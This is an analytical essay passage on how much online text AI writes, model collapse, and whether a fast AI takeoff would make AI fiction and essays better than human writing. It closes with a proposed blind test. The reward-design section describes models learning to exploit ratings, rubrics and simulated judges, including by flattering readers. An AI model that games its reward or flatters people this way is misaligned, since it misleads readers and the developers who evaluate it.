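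A higher estimate comes from the marketing firm Graphite, which looked only at new articles and counted those written mainly by AI. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the firm sampled 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl. AI wrote 35.9% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, but the share has stayed at about half since early 2025. Graphite used three detectors and reports average error rates below 2% for each. Its earlier study used one detector, which wrongly flagged about 4.2% of human articles as AI-written and missed about 0.6% of AI ones, according to TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*.

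The levelling off may be real, but detectors could also be missing more AI text than before. Error rates measured on known samples don't necessarily apply to newer models or to text that someone has edited. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, for example, detectors nearly always missed text from fine-tuned models.

None of these figures applies to newspapers or books. Common Crawl contains few paywalled pages, and many newspapers publish behind paywalls. Graphite's articles include product lists and other marketing material. Books are a separate source of training text. Outside the open web, the best evidence still comes from software checks of academic papers.

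### Will later models get worse or better?

A general collapse looks unlikely. About nine in ten pages in the 2026 sample showed no significant signs of AI, and developers can keep the archives they collected before ChatGPT existed. AI text is being added to human text rather than replacing it, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors stay limited in that case. The share of new articles is more worrying, since AI already writes about half of them. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, learning from fresh data slows down beyond that point. Language models are far more complicated than bell curves, so the exact threshold may not carry over, but new human text will probably become more valuable as its share falls.

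AI text should help later models when it restates human knowledge in a more useful form, or when it has passed a check that uses information the model doesn't have. It is more likely to do harm when developers collect it without checking it, especially when many texts share the same mistake or habit. That harm can continue even as models improve, because errors can be harder to notice in more fluent text, and many more people may publish it.

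Over a few generations, models could therefore get better at explaining science and quoting sources accurately while their stories became more alike. Average benchmark scores would probably rise throughout, because few benchmarks measure originality.

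## Would a fast takeoff make AI writing better than human writing?

If AI raced past human researchers, most people would guess that it would soon write better than human authors too. That guess depends on three premises:

1. A fast takeoff would produce AI that is far better than people at AI research.
2. Such AI could also write well, or could build another system that does.
3. People would recognise its writing as better than human writing.

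The first premise is nearly true by definition if AI research drives the takeoff. But the AI doing the research might not be brilliant. In Ord's "labour explosion", AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer, and millions of competent engineers could improve algorithms very quickly even if none of them could write a good novel.

The second premise is the most doubtful. General intelligence might carry over to writing, or AI researchers might deliberately build a system that writes well. In 2025 there was a simple reason to doubt both possibilities.

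### Why couldn't AI write a good blog post?

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that "powerful AI", which by its definition could write extremely good novels, might arrive in late 2026 or 2027. A few days later, nostalgebraist (2025) pointed out in *when will LLMs become human-level bloggers?* that such a system could obviously write a good blog post, and that existing models could not.

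Hardly anyone read AI-written blog posts for their own sake. Moderators usually removed them from LessWrong, a forum where many people expect AI to surpass humans soon, because the posts weren't good enough. Yet blog posts should be easy for a language model. They are short, so the writer doesn't have to keep a long plot consistent. Readers forgive mistakes if the idea is interesting, and models are trained on far more posts than any person has read.

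More data seemed unlikely to provide the missing ability, since models had already trained on plenty of blogs. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming might not provide it either. Training a model to be something other than a helpful assistant might help, but nostalgebraist saw little progress on that and little interest from the companies.

Nostalgebraist sees a chicken-and-egg problem in expecting automated AI researchers to work out how to make AI write better than humans. If those researchers are so clever, they should already be able to write a decent post. If they can, people must have given them that ability before the takeoff, and somebody still has to explain how.

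This argument has a gap, because a builder doesn't need the skill of the thing it builds. The programmers who made the first computer to beat the world chess champion could not have beaten the champion themselves. But chess games have clear winners, so the programmers could test whether a change had helped, while an AI researcher trying to build a better essayist would have no such result to go by.

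### What the replies explain

Several commenters on the post thought models lacked things to say more than they lacked reasoning. Writing a post about a weird rock takes hardly any reasoning, but somebody has to find the rock first. AI could make discoveries too, even if it could explore only the internet or mathematics. Another commenter found this view too mystical, since many popular posts just summarise research on a neglected topic. A program could search for such topics, but it would still have to recognise which findings would surprise a reader.

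This reply explains the weak AI posts of 2025 well, because models then typically wrote whatever they could from a short instruction. It also implies that AI posts should improve as agents spend days investigating a subject before they write. One commenter expected AI to reach human-level blogging within one or two years, but added that the average human blog is terrible.

Another reply was that human writing becomes harder to surpass as AI improves. Once a chatbot can explain a topic on request, people have less reason to publish an explanation, and the posts that still attract readers are those that AI can't easily match. Human writers also use AI to find ideas and edit their drafts. AI posts could therefore improve every year and never catch up. The commenter suggested comparing AI posts with human posts from a fixed year, such as 2020.

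The same commenter often preferred a chatbot's answers to human summaries on LessWrong. A private answer can be tailored to one reader's exact question, which a published post can't do. AI might therefore replace many blog posts even if it never writes one that a stranger would want to read.

Other replies pointed out that many readers stop as soon as a text seems to come from AI, and that some people read blogs partly to find others who share their interests. These are good reasons to expect human blogs to survive, but they are about who wrote a post, so they don't explain why the AI posts were weak. The original question was about writing that would be "straightforwardly good if a human wrote it".

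### AI proved famous theorems first

In 2026 AI did things that people find much harder than blogging. In November, it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. That month Anthropic and OpenAI also released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

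These results weaken nostalgebraist's argument as a case against powerful AI. It relied on the assumption that a system that fails at an easy task is far from succeeding at a very hard one. But tasks that are easy for people may not be easy for AI, and AI's weak blog posts turned out to be poor evidence of how soon it would prove famous theorems.

The same results strengthen the argument as a case against the second premise. AI can now surpass nearly everyone in mathematics, but nobody has shown a similar leap in its essays or novels. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, agents ran hundreds of experiments but wrote papers that the reviewers found hard to read. Those agents used an older model than the ones that produced the November proofs, so the newest models may write better. But at least in mathematics, a lack of things to say can no longer fully explain why AI writes poorly.

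Computers can easily check formal mathematical proofs, which helps explain why AI improved so quickly at mathematics. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts. The proof checker Lean can reject the other 9,999 without anyone reading them, and developers can train the next model on the one that worked. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem they meant, but that is usually far less work than checking the whole proof.

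Now suppose the same model writes a superb short story once in 10,000 attempts. An editor who spent 20 minutes on each story would need more than 3,300 hours to read them all, or over a year and a half of full-time work. The editor might also reject the superb story because it was strange or because it came after forty dull ones.

### Faster algorithms and slower prose

Cunningham and colleagues model how this difference could last through a takeoff. Better algorithms raise both narrow and broad capability, but only narrow capability helps to find better algorithms and so completes the feedback loop. Research could therefore keep accelerating even if AI's prose never improved. For the same reason, passing the threshold of 15% more research effort per point of capability would not show that AI was about to write well.

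Broad capability might also accelerate, depending on how much of each gain in algorithmic efficiency carries over to it and whether that share falls as efficiency rises.

Suppose each doubling of efficiency makes further progress in algorithms 15% faster but makes the next gain in efficiency 20% less useful for writing. Writing then improves 8% more slowly after each doubling, because 1.15 times 0.8 is 0.92. After ten doublings, algorithms are improving about four times as fast as at the start, and writing is improving less than half as fast. If the usefulness fell by only 10% with each doubling, improvement in writing would also speed up, but only slightly.

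Nobody has measured these numbers for writing. Cunningham and colleagues say the share could fall if a shortage of data held back other skills but not the ability to optimise algorithms. They also expect AI to help research most where results are easy to check. Both problems apply to writing, because excellent prose is scarce and slow to judge.

They acknowledge that dividing the two kinds of capability so cleanly is a strong simplification, and that progress on easily checked tasks may eventually carry over to others. Some parts of writing seem likely to benefit. For example, a model that can keep a large program consistent may also detect that a character's eyes change colour between chapters. A takeoff would probably improve reference works and reports, where a program can check many of the facts, before it improved novels.

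### How could developers train a model to write well?

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and every available reward for prose has weaknesses that training can exploit.

Ratings from ordinary readers are the most direct training signal. If readers choose between two openings, a model can learn to write better ones. It can also learn to flatter readers, end every chapter on a cliffhanger and avoid anything that needs a second reading. Counting how long people keep reading would reward the tricks that already make social media hard to put down. Developers could instead ask readers a month later what they remember, or whether they want another book by the same writer. Those answers would be harder to improve with tricks, but each round of training would have to wait a month for them.

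Expert editors are scarce, but they can write a rubric that an AI judge applies to millions of drafts. The rubric is a checklist of questions, such as whether the ending changes how the reader sees the beginning. This should work well for a legal memo, which has to cover certain points. In fiction, a model trained this way would probably learn the most obvious way to satisfy each item, so every story would end with a twist. A new kind of story might fail the checklist because the editors hadn't thought of it when they wrote the questions.

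Simulated readers are much faster than real ones. Developers train one model to predict how real people would respond to a text, then use its predictions to reward another model's writing. But the simulated reader will overrate some kinds of text, as Tutone and colleagues' AI judge did, and training will push the writing model to produce them. Developers would need to keep testing the simulated reader against real ones, especially on writing unlike anything in its training data.

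Training could also reward a model for imitating an author. A second model tries to tell the author's real passages from the imitations, and the writing model earns a reward when it fools the second model. This would remove the usual signs of AI writing, but the best possible result is a perfect copy of an existing author. An imperfect copy can be unpleasant. In *Writing For The AIs*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander complains that AI imitations of his style capture "all the quirks I hate most" and have nothing useful to communicate.

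Even honest mistakes by a judge limit how much selection can achieve. Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories whose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and the judge's errors are random and spread just as widely. On average, the story with the highest score will seem about 4.6 points better than the mean but be only about 2.3 points better. If the errors are spread three times as widely as the quality, the winner will seem about ten points better but be only about one point better. Training can widen this gap by making the kinds of story that the judge overrates more common.

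A takeoff would not make people read faster, which would also limit how quickly developers could get human feedback on whole books. Suppose they wanted ten readers for each of 10,000 AI novels. At almost seven hours per novel, that is about 670,000 hours of reading. At $15 an hour it would cost about $10 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. But 10,000 people reading for 20 hours a week would still need more than three weeks for one round, and after a few rounds some of them would be tired of the kinds of endings the model often writes.

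The best argument for the second premise is that far more capable AI would be far better at simulating readers. It could learn from millions of reviews and from records of where people abandoned a book. Good editors already predict readers' reactions without testing every sentence on the public. If AI learned to do this as well as the best editors, prose would become much more like a verifiable task. Developers would still need real readers to test whether the predictions held for books unlike those already written.

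### Is the skill already there?

AI writing may not need a takeoff to surpass human writing if models can already write much better than they usually do. Fine-tuning GPT-4o to write better short passages cost so little that most of the skill must have come from its original training, when it learned to predict text by thousands of authors.

That skill is only part of writing, since the fine-tuned models worked from scenes that other people had invented. Learning to predict human authors may also limit how well a model can write. Such a model could be capable of their range, but drawing that out would not obviously make it better than they are.

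The result suggests that companies' priorities matter more than the speed of AI research. nostalgebraist thought AI fiction had barely improved since GPT-4, partly because fiction is worth less money than programming and few people at the AI labs seemed to care about it. A company that wanted a model that writes good novels could start training one now.

A takeoff could still improve AI fiction by making research labour very cheap. When a team of human researchers costs millions of dollars a year, improving short stories has to compete with improving code. If AI could do the same work for a few hundred dollars, someone would probably try it as a side project. I think a takeoff is more likely to improve fiction this way than by producing a general intelligence that happens to have literary talent, though the side project would still need readers.

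### Would people recognise better writing?

The third premise is easier to accept for moderate improvements than for enormous ones. Ordinary readers already tend to prefer AI's short fiction in blind tests, so they might come to prefer its novels without a takeoff. Experts are harder to persuade, but they changed their preference when the style improved.

Fiction for people may have a ceiling that mathematics lacks. People can check a proof they could never have found, but a story has to affect its reader. If human readers can't appreciate what is good about a novel, the novel is no better for them, even if another AI rates it highly. Alexander doubts that a superintelligence would have much use for an improved version of his style, because it could directly use whatever the style was good for.

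Readers might dismiss an essay's insight in 2027 and recognise it in 2030, after its claims turn out to be true. Readers can also prefer an essay for bad reasons. nostalgebraist explicitly excluded a kind of AI writing that seems insightful but doesn't resemble anything a person would write. A system trained hard on readers' approval might produce such writing, and it would count as a success in a blind comparison.

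### What did forecasters expect?

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write bestselling fiction before it could routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals. They expected AI to outperform people at writing high-school essays by 2026 and bestsellers by 2049, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Their median estimates for when AI would have an even chance of doing each task were 30 years for a bestseller and 50 for the theorems, according to Levermore (2023).

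Levermore judged that by early 2023, AI was ahead of those forecasts in text generation and programming but behind them in robotics and games. Levermore did not yet count the essay milestone as met, which required writing a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass a plagiarism detector. Models that now match professionals on many reports can almost certainly do that, so 2026 was a reasonable forecast, if slightly late.

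After ChatGPT's release, AI researchers' forecast for when AI could write a bestseller moved from around 2038 in the 2022 survey to around 2030 in the 2023 survey, according to The Decoder. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 forecasts for 39 tasks. Respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do all but six of them within ten years. One of the six was solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem.

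So researchers were far too cautious about mathematics, and may have been wrong about whether it or a bestseller would come first. The bestseller forecast is harder to grade. It was for a novel or short story "good enough" for the *New York Times* list, and the survey defined a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to try. A laboratory might be able to do it but never try. Sales also depend on fame and marketing, so an AI novel could reach the list because of publicity about its being written by an AI.

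The survey also gives little support to the idea that AI can write well only after a takeoff. Respondents expected AI to write a bestseller decades before it could fully replace human AI researchers, though the question about jobs had a different format, which may have produced later dates. They were also unsure how quickly AI would improve once it could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

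Public forecasts about AI writing depend on both how well AI will write and whether people will accept its work. In Metaculus' *When will LessWrong first curate an AI-written post*, 14 forecasters estimated when the forum's editors would feature an AI post without anyone having revealed that AI wrote it. Their central date was September 2025, with a range from October 2024 to March 2027. Such a post could already exist, because nobody would know until its author confessed. In another Metaculus question, 136 forecasters gave a 33% chance that AI would write a quarter of *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050. That would require much more than one good novel, and publishers' rules or readers' loyalty to human authors could prevent it even if AI wrote superbly.

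AI has now proved unsolved theorems, which is one part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI. Writing extremely good novels is another part, and no public test shows a model doing that.

Alexander's prediction about essays is more modest. He thinks AI still needs people like him to review the evidence on a topic and summarise it well, but that it will do this equally well in "a few years". This seems more likely to come true soon than his prediction about novels, because much of the work is finding sources, checking claims and explaining them clearly. Agents that can research for days already do some of it. AI has so far been worse at choosing questions that nobody else thought to ask.

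### A fair test

A test that avoided the weaknesses of the existing comparisons would begin with a fixed human standard, using the same human works every year. The organisers could choose books, stories and essays published in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, with some drawn at random from professionally published work and others from the shortlists of major prizes.

The AI would get only a genre and a length, with no human outline, scene or draft. It could research, plan and revise for as long as its developers were willing to pay, but nobody could edit the result, and every finished work would enter the test, including the failures. The AI might have trained on the human works, so the organisers would check for copied passages and exclude judges who had read the originals.

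Judges would read whole works without knowing who wrote them. Half would be ordinary readers who like the genre, and half would be editors, critics or professional writers. The organisers would report the two groups' verdicts separately, because an average could hide a sharp disagreement between them. For essays, specialists would also check the facts and say whether they had learned anything new.

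The test must be large enough to detect a slight preference. If judges really prefer AI writing 55% of the time, the organisers need about 780 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual significance level. They would need about 190 comparisons if the true figure were 60%, and about 4,900 if it were 52%.

Getting independent comparisons is difficult. If 780 people compare the same two novels, we learn which of those two people prefer, but very little about AI and human novels in general. Suppose ten judges read each pair, and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.2 because some books are better than others. The test then needs about 2,200 comparisons, spread over about 220 pairs. For novels, that would take about 29,000 hours of reading and cost roughly $440,000 at $15 an hour, and expert judges would cost more. Short stories of 5,000 words would take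 a twentieth of the time.

Two more groups of judges would cover what blind comparisons of single works miss. One group would read six works by one AI system and six by one human author, then say which writer they would choose for a seventh. The other would see true labels, which would show how much of the preference for human authors remains when readers know who wrote each work.

Repeating the test every year would also test the second premise directly. If AI research became five times as fast but AI still won only 40% of comparisons with the 2020 novels, fast progress in algorithms would have done little for fiction. If AI's share of wins rose with each new generation of models, without developers working specifically on fiction, that would be good evidence that general progress was improving fiction too.
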